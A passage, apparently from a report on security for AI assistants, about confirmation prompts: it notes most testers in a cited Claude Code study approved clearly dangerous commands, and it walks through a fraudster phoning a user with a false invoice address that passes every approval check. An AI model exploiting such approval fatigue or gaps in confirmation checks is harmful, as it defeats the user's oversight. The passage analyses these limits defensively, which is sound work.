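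Many cells in the table are marked "asks", which means the outcome depends on the user's answer. Most testers in the Claude Code study did not refuse even a clearly dangerous command. Irshad and colleagues cite a long line of research showing that people stop noticing warnings they see often and respond better to clear, specific ones. A good card can help the user notice a strange address, but she may still not read the card.

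A user can read a confirmation card carefully and still approve the wrong thing. Suppose a fraudster phones her, claims to work for her supplier and gives her a new address for invoices. She asks the assistant to send an invoice there, checks the address on the card on her phone and unlocks her passkey to approve the email. Every check passes because the request is genuine, the card is accurate and the approval covers exactly one email. But she meant the invoice to reach her supplier, and no check on a click, message or signature can show what a user meant to happen.
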